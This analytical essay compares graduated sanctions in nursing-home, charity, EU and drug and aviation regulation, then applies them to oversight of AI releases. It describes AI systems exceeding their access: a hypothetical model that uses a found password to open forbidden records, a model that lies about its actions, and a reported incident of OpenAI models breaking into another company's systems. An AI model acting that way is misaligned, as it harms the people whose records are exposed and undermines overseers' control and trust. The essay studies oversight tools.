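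In 1986 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reviewed nursing home regulation. Its chapter *Enforcing Compliance with Federal Standards* reports that states rarely ended a home's contract, because they didn't want to close homes and move frail residents. The federal agency recorded 159 terminations between 1980 and 1984, roughly one home in 500 each year. State officials reported 129 for 1983 alone, so the federal count may be too low. Another 967 Medicare contracts ended at the home's own request, sometimes because the home couldn't or wouldn't correct its faults. The official count therefore probably misses some forced exits, as happens with chief executives who resign before they are fired.

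Termination was also slow. A home that appealed could often stay open for months or years, and the court often reversed the decision if the home had fixed its faults by the hearing. Inspectors in six states said that 10% to 15% of their homes corrected their faults after one inspection and failed the next. Some inspectors called these "yo-yo" homes. In 1987 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 41% of skilled nursing facilities had failed three inspections in a row on at least one of the requirements most likely to affect patients' health and safety.

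Many states already had smaller sanctions under their own licensing laws. In 1983, 13 of the 26 states that could fine a home did so, 900 times in all. Of the 32 states that could stop a home from admitting new residents, 15 used the power. Of the 44 states that could revoke a licence, 15 did so, only 59 times in all. States used the milder sanctions more readily, but about half the states that had each one did not use it that year. States that gave their inspection agencies more money and trained inspectors in enforcement used sanctions more. Only 20 of 47 states had written guidelines on when to take formal action.

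The Institute of Medicine recommended that the federal government adopt fines, bans on admissions, and receivership, in which an outsider temporarily runs the nursing home. In 1987 Congress added fines of up to $10,000 a day, temporary managers, on-site monitors, and orders to train staff or follow a set plan of correction. It also widened an existing power to refuse payment for new residents. The rules for using these sanctions didn't take effect until July 1995, partly because they were controversial.

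GAO's *Nursing Homes* (1999) followed 74 homes in four states, chosen from among the worst. State inspectors had referred these homes for sanctions 241 times, and the federal agency had sent out many notices:

| Sanction | Notices | Never took effect |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for new residents | 176 | 97 |
| Fine | 115 | 78 |
| Termination | 44 | 31 |

The agency was willing to start using the new measures. But most homes had 30 to 60 days to correct their faults before the state referred them, and then 15 to 20 days' notice of the sanction. A home that fixed the problem in time usually escaped the sanction, and could then let its standards slip again. Of the 74 homes, 69 went back through the process at least once. Nationally, the share of homes with faults that had harmed residents or put them in serious danger was 28% at the start of the period and 27% at the end.

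Congress had meant fines to close this gap, since a fine could cover every day of a violation even if the home later corrected it. However, a home didn't have to pay while it was appealing. One Texas chain appealed 62 of its 76 fines, and by February 1999 more than 700 cases were waiting for a decision. (The 78 fines in the table include many under appeal, some of which may have taken effect later.)

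Termination took effect 13 times in the sample, but six of those homes were later readmitted to the programmes, and three of the six soon had serious problems again. Inspectors weren't allowed to count a readmitted home's old record when deciding whether to class it as a poor performer. GAO pointed out that, as a result, a home with a bad history could be better off for having been terminated.

After the agency tightened its rules, GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) re-examined 63 of the same homes. The share of fines that took effect had risen from 32% to 86%, but almost half the homes still moved in and out of compliance between 2000 and 2005, eight of them at least seven times.

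One reason was that the fines were small. For faults that didn't put residents in immediate danger, the median was $350 a day in the later years, when the maximum was $3,000. A home that saved $500 a day by employing too few nurses would still be $150 a day better off after a $350 fine, even if the fine covered every day of the violation. One official told GAO that the agency hesitated to go above $200 a day, partly because it feared bankrupting homes, the same worry that had made termination so hard to use.

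The rules also let a home avoid tougher treatment by leaving a fault uncorrected. From 2000, a home found to have harmed residents at two successive inspections was supposed to lose its grace period, but only if it had corrected the first fault before inspectors found the second.

Nationally, the share of homes found to have serious faults fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 17% in 2005, but GAO doubted that the improvement was real because inspectors had been understating serious problems for years. In 2005 they found such faults in about 4% of Florida's homes and 44% of Connecticut's, and care is unlikely to have differed that much. The federal agency itself was concerned that the tougher policy might have affected how often states cited serious faults. If inspectors did hold back because the consequences were harsher, they acted as Old Bailey juries had in capital cases.

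The agency rarely used some of the new measures. Even a mild measure can be hard to use if nobody has prepared for it. The agency installed temporary managers in just 14 homes between 2003 and 2008, according to I Advance Senior Care's *‘Temporary management’ imposed on inadequate facilities*. In the 1990s, officials in three of the four states that GAO visited had said they had no pool of qualified people to serve as temporary managers.

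American nursing homes may well be better than they were. The National Academies (2022) described many important improvements over four decades, along with ineffective responses to the problems that remained. But besides adding smaller sanctions, the 1987 law rewrote the standards so that inspectors judged the care residents received instead of the home's capacity to provide it. Even if the law improved care, the improvement might have come from the new standards rather than the smaller sanctions.

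### American charities

An American charity can lose its tax exemption if it lets insiders take its money. Until 1996, revocation was the only penalty for this at most charities. The IRS was reluctant to use it because it could hurt the people the charity served without punishing the insiders who had profited (Tax Notes, 1995). If a food bank's director arranged to be paid twice what the job was worth, revocation might leave less money for food while the director kept the salary. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the penalty also seemed too drastic for minor or accidental violations, so the IRS often didn't enforce it.

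Congress had already adopted a milder sanction for private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. In 1969 it introduced penalty taxes on foundations' dealings with insiders. A commission on philanthropy suggested extending this approach to other charities in 1977, according to an article from the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, and Congress did so in 1996.

The 1996 law taxes the insider on the excess, which is whatever he or she received beyond the value of what the charity got. Brauer and Friedlander explain in *Section 4958 Update* that the insider must also correct the transaction or face a second tax of 200% of the excess. If the food bank's director were overpaid by $100,000 and refused to correct it, he or she would owe another $200,000. Managers who knowingly took part may also have to pay.

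An insider can avoid the tax by correcting the transaction within 90 days of a formal notice, but only if the violation had a reasonable cause and wasn't due to wilful neglect (ICNL's *Voluntary Organizations and Civil Society*). This is stricter than the nursing-home rules, under which a home could usually avoid a sanction by fixing the fault in time, whatever the reason for it.

The IRS has used the new taxes, but it lost its best-known early case. It accused the family behind three home healthcare agencies in Mississippi of acquiring the agencies' assets for less than they were worth. The IRS imposed the taxes, the milder sanction, and also revoked the agencies' exemptions. *IRS targets excess benefit transactions* reports that in 2002 the Tax Court upheld taxes on more than $5 million of excess benefits but overturned the revocation. An appeals court threw out the taxes in 2006.

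The Tax Court's decision suggests that adding a smaller sanction may make the drastic one harder to defend, because a court may ask why the smaller one wasn't enough. Overseers could then use the drastic sanction less often, even when they want to impose it.

It is much harder to tell whether charities' insiders behave better. Insider dealing is easy to hide, and a rise in penalty taxes could mean more cheating or more audits. A fair test would need counts of revocations and penalty taxes over many years, and an independent measure of how often insiders overpay themselves. The case is good evidence only that lawyers and officials thought revocation too blunt.

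### The European Union, Hungary and Poland

Article 7 of the EU's main treaty allows the member governments to suspend the voting rights of a country that seriously and persistently violates the union's basic values, such as the rule of law. Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) calls it the "nuclear option". All the governments except the accused must first agree that the violation exists. The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, mainly over political control of the courts, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. The two governments were allies, and each could block a decision against the other. The EU has never suspended a country's vote, and the Hungarian procedure was "largely stalled for years", according to Daily News Hungary.

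The power to suspend Hungary's vote went unused for a different reason from the nursing-home power. Many governments might have accepted the damage from using it, but they didn't have enough votes, much as Ilya Sutskever long lacked a majority on OpenAI's board.

In 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that allows it to withhold budget money when violations of the rule of law put that money at risk. A weighted majority of governments is enough to approve this, so a country's single ally can't block it. In December 2022 the governments used the regulation against Hungary. They suspended 55% of the commitments in three programmes, mostly money for poorer regions, and barred new EU commitments to the trusts that run many Hungarian universities (The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026)). The suspension came to about €6.3 billion. The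 Commission had proposed 65%, but the governments could reduce the share because Hungary had made some of the changes they wanted, whereas a suspension of voting rights can't be made partial.

Separate rules held back even more money. Hungary had a claim on more than €10.4 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund but had received none of it by July 2026 (Bonini, 2026). Another set of conditions blocked nearly €22 billion of regional funding until December 2023. The Commission then released €10.2 billion after Hungary changed its laws on the courts, while the 2020 regulation continued to block about €6.35 billion (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023).

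Withholding the money did bring some legal changes while Viktor Orbán was prime minister. But the December release came a day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine, and critics in the European Parliament suspected that the money was released in exchange for his cooperation. An overseer that can lift a sanction in parts can trade each part for improvements or for something else it wants.

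Most of the reform came after voters removed Orbán in April 2026. Within weeks the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, agreed a package with the Commission to release about €16.4 billion (Brussels Signal's *Brussels unblocks €16.4 billion for Hungary after Magyar agrees reforms, as expected* (2026)). The government says it has since amended more than 100 pieces of legislation to fight corruption and make public spending more transparent. On October 13 the EU lifted the 2022 measures and released €4.2 billion (Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026)), about €2.1 billion less than it had frozen. Hungary had permanently lost at least €1 billion of the difference at the end of 2024, because suspended money lapses after two years.

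By November 20, Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the full recovery payment, and officials expected only a "minimal" deduction for the unmet one (Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026)). The Article 7 procedure was still open, eight years after it began. The EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament, was calling for it to end. tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026) reports that Parliament could end it in early 2027.

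It isn't clear how much of this the withheld money achieved. Orbán made some concessions but held out for more than three years, which suggests that withholding even billions of euros has limited influence on a government that thinks reform would threaten its hold on power. The suspension may have helped to defeat him, since Magyar campaigned on getting the money released, and it gave the new government a strong reason to pass the reforms quickly. But voters had plenty of other reasons to want a change, and Magyar might have passed many of the same laws anyway.

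The EU put similar pressure on Poland without using the 2020 regulation, by holding back money under other conditions. A new government took office in December 2023, and two months later the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. It closed the Article 7 procedure in May 2024. The Polish parliament had not yet passed most of the promised court reforms, and the president could veto them, so the EU was rewarding a credible plan more than completed reforms.

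### Who bears the loss

In all three cases the drastic power would have hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Of the smaller sanctions, only the charity taxes solve this problem, because they fall on whoever took the money. Nursing-home fines can come out of the budget for residents' care. The EU's measures kept Hungarian students and researchers out of exchange and research programmes while the ministers responsible stayed in office. Overseers who worry about hurting the wrong people tend to make even small sanctions smaller, as the nursing-home agency did with its fines.

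The cases also give little support to Ayres and Braithwaite's hope that patient escalation makes the drastic sanction easier to use. Terminations were less than 1% of nursing-home sanctions between 2000 and 2005, even though some homes repeatedly harmed residents. Two homes that GAO reviewed had been cited 21 and 26 times for harming residents before they closed voluntarily. The EU withheld money from Hungary but never suspended its vote. The smaller sanctions may have been enough for Hungary, but that is hard to believe of the two homes.

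### The missing comparison

None of these reforms had a control group. The nursing-home sanctions took effect across the United States at the same time, so no similar homes remained under the old system. Inspectors also didn't have to record how severe faults were before July 1995, so the numbers of serious faults before and after the reform can't simply be compared. In Hungary, several conditions were holding back money at once, and then the government changed, which makes the effect of any one condition hard to separate.

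GAO chose homes for their bad records, so its sample included few that a modest fine had already led to comply. The auditors could therefore see the new measures' failures much more easily than their successes. The sampled homes might also have been worse if termination had still been the only threat.

Legislators add smaller sanctions when a drastic one has visibly failed. If a regulator's single drastic power keeps everyone compliant, nobody holds hearings or asks for a reform, so there is no before-and-after case to study. These three reforms therefore can't show how often a lone drastic power works. They are better evidence of what happens after an overseer that couldn't use its old power gets new ones and still needs the staff, money and will to use them.

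## Delays, conditional approvals, required fixes and public reports

Most of the sanctions in those reforms took away money, which is rarely useful for a board or trust that oversees one company. Delays, conditional approvals, required fixes and public reports affect decisions more directly, and they suit almost any overseer with some say over a release, product or plan.

A delay changes only when the organization may act. A conditional approval lets the organization act now on stated terms, and the overseer can withdraw it if the organization doesn't meet them. A required fix is an order to correct a named fault by a set date. A public report informs other people but leaves the organization free to carry on.

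Overseers often combine these measures. An order to keep a product off the market until the maker has repaired it is both a delay and a required fix. But each measure requires the overseer to know different things, and each goes wrong in a different way.

Suppose an AI company wants to release a new model on March 1, and the model has passed every test but one. Testers gave it 40 office tasks on a computer where someone had left a password in a file. In 3 of the 40 runs, the model used the password to open records it had no permission to see. The engineers think the instructions were ambiguous, but the testers think the model will do the same thing to customers. The company's safety committee, the overseer here, doesn't know who is right.

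### Moving the date

The committee could postpone the release by three weeks and ask the testers to repeat the test with clearer instructions. To do this, it needs to know only that the question is open and that three weeks of work might answer it. Three cases in 40 runs is a rate of 7.5%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 20%. If another 400 runs produced 30 cases, the plausible range would narrow to between about 5% and 11%, and the engineers could no longer blame the instructions. If those 400 runs produced no cases, the rate with clear instructions would probably be below 1%.

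Managers dislike delays because they lose sales while they wait. If a delay lasts until testing is finished, they have a reason to help the testers finish quickly. They have little reason to help if it ends on a fixed date, because helping won't shorten it. But a delay with no fixed end can turn into a stop that nobody decided on if the testers are short of staff or the committee keeps raising new questions.

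A delay costs more when rivals are close. Say the model would bring in $10 million a week for a year, until its successor replaces it. With no rival nearby, a three-week delay costs at most $30 million, and less if customers wait. Now say a rival will release a similar model on March 15, during the delay, and a fifth of the customers would choose it and stay for the year. The company then also loses $2 million a week for the other 49 weeks, another $98 million. A one-week delay would have ended before the rival's launch and cost at most $10 million.

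An overseer that knows when rivals are likely to launch can sometimes delay a release for a week of testing with little harm to the company, but the third week may do several times as much harm as the first. When rivals are close, a committee that worries about the company's position may also be less willing to order any delay.

There is little good evidence on delays alone. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes a case close to a delay, involving Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, demanded that the maker, Sarepta, halt shipments. Normally the FDA would have proposed a withdrawal instead and gone through notices and appeals. Patients and their parents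 campaigned for the drug's return, and the agency later allowed treatment again for patients who could still walk.

The FDA avoided months of procedure and could partly reverse its action, which are the usual advantages of a delay. But it also surprised people, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues present the case as a warning against abrupt action outside the normal rules. It's hard to tell whether the agency learned much during the pause or just gave way. Overseers should face less of this trouble if they publish in advance when they may order a delay and what would end one. OpenAI's safety committee has requested delays, and it at least has a recognised right to do so.

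### Permission on terms

The committee could instead let the company release the model on March 1 to 500 business customers. The company would have to log each time the model used a password, send the committee the logs each week, and repeat the disputed test by April 1. If the committee found more than two unauthorized uses in the logs, the customers would lose access. Otherwise, the committee would allow a wider release.

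A staged release like this is a conditional approval, because the limit on users is one of the terms and the overseer can withdraw or widen the permission as results come in. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model took a similar form. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed that assessed risk should determine how a company releases a model, and it listed "deployment with appropriate safeguards" as an option between an unrestricted release and none.

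With 500 customers, a fault does far less damage than with millions, and the committee sees how the model behaves in real offices. The company earns some money and has something to lose if it breaks the terms. However, the committee has to define failure in advance and have a way to detect it. It also needs customers to reach the model through the company's own servers, where the company can cut off access. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people will keep their copies whatever the committee decides.

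American drug regulators introduced a form of conditional approval, called accelerated approval, in 1992, during the HIV/AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while companies ran long trials. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is an early measure, such as how long a cancer goes without growing, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

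Accelerated approval has helped many patients. Merck estimates that it brought the company's cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. According to a study cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, accelerated approvals had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 cancer patients by 2022. About half of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2021 have become full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

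Companies have been less reliable about the trials. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals through the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials between 5 and 12 years late. Those 35 were only about one in eight approvals, but Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with late trials. Some companies hadn't enrolled any patients more than a year after approval, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*.

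A company that is already selling its drug gains only a little from a good trial result and could lose all its sales after a bad one. The trial also gets harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor are less willing to join a study where they might get a placebo. The same reasons would probably apply to an AI company. Once the 500 customers have the model, the disputed password test becomes less urgent to everyone except the testers.

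Withdrawing an approval can take years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. The confirmatory trial failed to show that it worked, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The company contested the withdrawal, and that dispute alone took 30 months. The FDA had earlier taken 11 months to withdraw its approval of the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer.

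In 2022 Congress gave the FDA more control over how these approvals are granted and withdrawn. The agency can now refuse approval until the confirmatory trial is under way, and can set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date (FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025)). Companies must report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year. To withdraw an approval, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the FDA must explain its proposal, offer the company a meeting, let it appeal in writing, take public comments, and convene an advisory committee if the company asks for one.

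The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024, *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). The process took seven months. But this was an easy test, because the drug was already off the US market when the FDA made its decision (American Hospital Association, *FDA withdraws accelerated approval of myeloma drug*).

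For cancer drugs, the average time from accelerated to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Most of the later period came before the 2022 law, so the law can't explain much of the drop. The recent averages may also be too low if the slowest recent cases are still unfinished.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three companies that have ever formally contested a withdrawal. The FDA has withdrawn 25 approvals for cancer uses since 2021, and in most cases the company gave up the approval when the agency asked. The formal power therefore seems to restrain companies mostly without the FDA using it, though a company may also readily give up a use that no longer earns much.

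The pathway works worst when the evidence is poor and patients badly want the drug. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, another Sarepta drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Patients' levels of a key muscle protein had risen to less than 1% of normal, but important FDA staff thought at least 10% was necessary. Sarepta has missed its deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells the drug. Each year a product stays on the market, stopping it would disappoint more users, so the overseer finds it harder to use the power it kept in reserve. This is a good reason for the safety committee to start with 500 customers rather than five million.

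The option of conditional approval can also tempt an overseer to approve something it should refuse. In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after an advisory committee had voted against full approval. A later audit, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, criticised 3 of the 24 approvals it examined. In all three, the FDA had gone ahead despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the trial for the third is late.

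Despite these faults, the FDA does use accelerated approval. It has granted about nine a year on average since 1992, and 12 in 2025 by early December, according to its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*.

### Naming the fault

If the committee believed the testers, it could order the engineers to stop the model from using passwords that nobody had given it. The company might be allowed to release the model on March 1, but it would have to install the fix by March 15 or take the model offline. Managers would keep most of their sales and know exactly what to do, and the committee could check whether they had done it.

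Requiring a fix takes much more knowledge than imposing a delay. The committee must know what the fault is, believe that somebody can repair it in two weeks, and have a test that would show whether the repair works. Suppose the real fault is that the model ignores limits on its access whenever they get in the way of a task. If the engineers trained it only to leave password files alone, it would pass the test but might still open the same records through a colleague's unlocked account.

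Aviation regulators order fixes through airworthiness directives. Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator, issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive sets out inspections, repairs and limits on use. An operator that hasn't complied breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft, so missing the deadline in effect grounds the aircraft.

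Operators can propose a different repair or deadline, and can use it if the FAA agrees that it is safe enough. They can also often get permission to fly an aircraft to the place that will repair it. An AI company's overseer could likewise let the company propose a different fix or deadline. The overseer would then need to judge whether a fix was adequate, but wouldn't have to design it. Directives also suit AI models well, because a company usually serves many customers from identical copies, and a fault in one copy is in all of them.

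A directive can work within days. In 2025, an incident on a JetBlue flight led Airbus to discover that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data in about 6,000 of its A320-family aircraft. Airbus alerted airlines on November 28. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that the European regulator then ordered airlines to install a sound flight-control computer by November 30 or ground the aircraft. By December 1, about three days after the alert, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

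Several things made this easy. The software repair mostly reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, though some older aircraft needed new hardware (ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025)). Airbus had found the fault itself and wanted it fixed. Airlines could also earn money from each aircraft again as soon as they had repaired it, which gave them a reason to work quickly that a blanket grounding would not have.

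A required fix can leave the fault in place, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had given a false reading, and software called MCAS had responded by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive that let the aircraft keep flying but gave owners three days to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots what to do if the nose was pushed down this way (AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max*).

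The FAA also told Boeing to work on the software, which would take longer. FlightGlobal reports that an internal FAA analysis estimated the flight-control system, if left unchanged, could cause 15 fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

The first directive left the faulty software in place and relied on pilots to react in time. Boeing had evidence that they might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. In February 2019 a senior FAA official still called the Lion Air crash a "one off" and blamed poor piloting. An overseer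 that orders a fix usually depends on the organization it oversees to diagnose the problem, and that organization may have reasons to prefer a diagnosis with a cheap fix.

The replacement directive was far more demanding than the first. FAA (2020) required new flight-control and display software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a check flight before each aircraft returned to service. According to FAA (2022), Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS would switch on and reset. The list of fixes grew as reviewers found a rare computer failure that would also have needed a quick reaction from pilots, and wiring that broke the separation rules. Neither had caused the crashes. The grounding lasted about 20 months, and it is some of the best evidence that a long delay can uncover faults nobody was looking for, if people spend the time testing.

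The overseer can replace a required fix that turns out to be wrong, as the FAA did, but it can't undo what happens in the meantime. If the committee isn't sure of the diagnosis, it would do better to limit who uses the model until it has seen that the repair works.

### Telling other people

Even a committee with no power over the release could report publicly that the model used a password without permission in 3 of 40 test runs, that the engineers blame the instructions, and that the company is releasing the model anyway. Customers could then move their passwords somewhere safer or buy another model. Employees and regulators could ask awkward questions.

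The committee can publish a report without knowing who is right or how to fix the problem, but its facts must be accurate. It can correct a false alarm but can't make people forget it, and the company could lose customers permanently. Managers who feel betrayed may also tell the committee less next time. If the report describes a weakness in too much detail, attackers can exploit that weakness.

The best study of this kind of pressure concerns American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules, but it and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. Until May 2009, OSHA's regional offices decided for themselves when to publicise an inspection. That month, headquarters told them all to send press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines when penalties reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA didn't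 announce these cutoffs.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, except that OSHA is more likely to have publicised the larger penalty. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 km. Those workplaces also had fewer serious accidents, so the improvement wasn't limited to paperwork.

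The 73% is an indirect estimate. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) reported that workplaces near a penalty just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations each than those near one just below it. But OSHA didn't follow its rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each actual release, against an average of 2.4. The division makes any error in the 0.45 about four times as large, so the 73% is less exact than it sounds. As a check, Johnson tried several made-up cutoffs and found no effect at any of them.

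Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. The draft's estimate was at least 40, but it counted only the 20 or so inspected workplaces within 5 km, which improved at least twice as much as they would have after inspections of their own. The effect reaches as far as 50 km, according to slides from Johnson (2022), and including the workplaces beyond 5 km seems to account for most of the difference. Press releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to publish until it inspects a workplace.

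Publicity seems to have worked through people who could put pressure on an employer. Nearby workplaces improved a great deal where unions were strong, but not at all where they were weak. Customers can also apply pressure. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

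These results only partly carry over to an AI company. Most of the benefit came from other employers who wanted to avoid the same treatment, and a board has no other companies to deter. The draft also found signs that the named workplaces improved, but from a small sample. But staff at leading AI companies can easily find other jobs, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much pressure they can exert when they agree, so they may be more like workers with a strong union. A report would still do little if they thought the test result was trivial.

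Meta's Oversight Board has tried a more formal version. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the board to hear appeals against its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board began work in 2020. It makes binding rulings on individual posts and can also recommend changes to Meta's wider rules. Meta can reject these recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly.

Turner (2026) writes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had answered 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025. Some led to visible changes. Meta began labelling AI-made content in 2024 after the board called for it. It also agreed to tell more users when it had removed their posts at a government's request, and over a year the share who received such a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

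The overall success rate depends on what counts as success. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* puts it at 74% of 317 recommendations, but this includes work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists the status of 89 recommendations. Meta had completed 21, was still working on 49 and had classed 17 as long-term. The list may leave out recommendations that Meta finished earlier, so 21 out of 89 probably understates the board's record.

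A company that has to answer recommendations but not act on them can agree and then delay. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) explains that the board deals with this partly by counting a recommendation as implemented only after Meta supplies proof. After five years the board still admitted to frustrations, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Meta also pays for the board, which may make some people doubt its independence. Even so, a right to a public answer within a week or two would take an AI company little effort to grant. In the example, managers would have to explain in writing why 3 runs in 40 didn't worry them, and some might find they couldn't.

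### The four tools beside a full stop

The committee can use more than one of these tools. It could postpone the release for a week to repeat the test, then allow 500 customers to use the model, and order a specific repair once the testers understood the cause. That way, it would use each tool at about the time it knew enough to use it well. But this sequence would be wrong if the password problem could do serious and permanent damage even among 500 customers. In that case, the committee should have the repair, and proof that it works, before anyone gets the model.

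A full stop here would mean refusing to release the model at all. The committee could do that without a diagnosis or a repair, but it would need enough evidence to justify losing the entire release, and 3 runs out of 40 probably isn't enough.

| Tool | How it presses | What the overseer must know | Main costs | Can the overseer reverse it? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Managers lose sales until it ends | That a question is open and time could answer it | Lost sales, far higher if a rival launches first; testers' time | Yes, but not the lost time | Nobody uses the time to learn anything |
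| Conditional approval | Managers could lose a permission they already profit from | What would count as failure, and how to see it | Limited sales; monitoring; some harm to early users | Yes, but less easily as users come to depend on the product | The organization misses the terms and keeps the permission |
| Required fix | Managers must repair the fault by a deadline or stop | What the fault is, and how to test a repair | The repair; expert checking | Yes, but not any harm done while a bad fix was in place | The organization repairs the wrong thing |
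| Public report | Customers, staff and regulators may react | Facts solid enough to publish | Lost trust and sales; less candour from managers afterwards | No, only correct it | Nobody with influence cares |
| Full stop | Managers lose the whole release | Enough to justify the entire loss | All the sales and benefits; often the overseer's own position | Sometimes, but customers and staff may have left | The overseer doesn't dare use it, or uses it by mistake |

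## What the overseers of AI companies can do short of a stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has most of these tools. Its powers come from agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have opposed the company's restructuring. Anthropic's trust and the public authorities have quite different tools, and outsiders know little about how they have used some of them.

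### The powers of OpenAI's committee

The agreements let the committee require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this power among the commitments Delaware secured, in almost the same words as California's agreement.

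The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most dangerous abilities a model might have, such as skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An overseer tied to these thresholds could do nothing about a fault they don't cover. Suppose testers find that a model often lies about what it has done, but its skill at cyberattacks is well below the High level. Even if managers argued that the thresholds permit a release, the committee could tell them to deal with the lying first.

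Ordinarily, managers decide, and under the framework the committee "provides oversight" of their decisions. That phrase could mean anything from reading a summary to overruling them. The 2025 agreements settle the matter in the committee's favour, but the framework is older than the agreements. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't updated it to mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. Someone who learned the company's rules from the framework could reasonably think that management had the last word. (A new version was on its way in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

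The agreement with the California Attorney General also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the overseer can't decide, a release that needs its approval waits, whereas one it can only veto goes ahead. A committee with an approval right can hold up a model by asking a good question, without voting for a delay or defending one in public. The delay gives managers a reason to answer quickly and fully. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fallback outcome is a wait, and an overseer that finds the fallback acceptable can ask for a lot in exchange for its approval.

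It isn't clear how far this right extends. OpenAI has published neither the contract that was to contain it nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, and it hasn't explained what it counts as "safety and security". The committee may have to approve every major release, or managers may decide which releases raise a safety question and therefore when they need approval. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to reveal, for example, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

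The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release. This mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, broke into another company's systems during internal testing. Authority over releases alone would not have helped.

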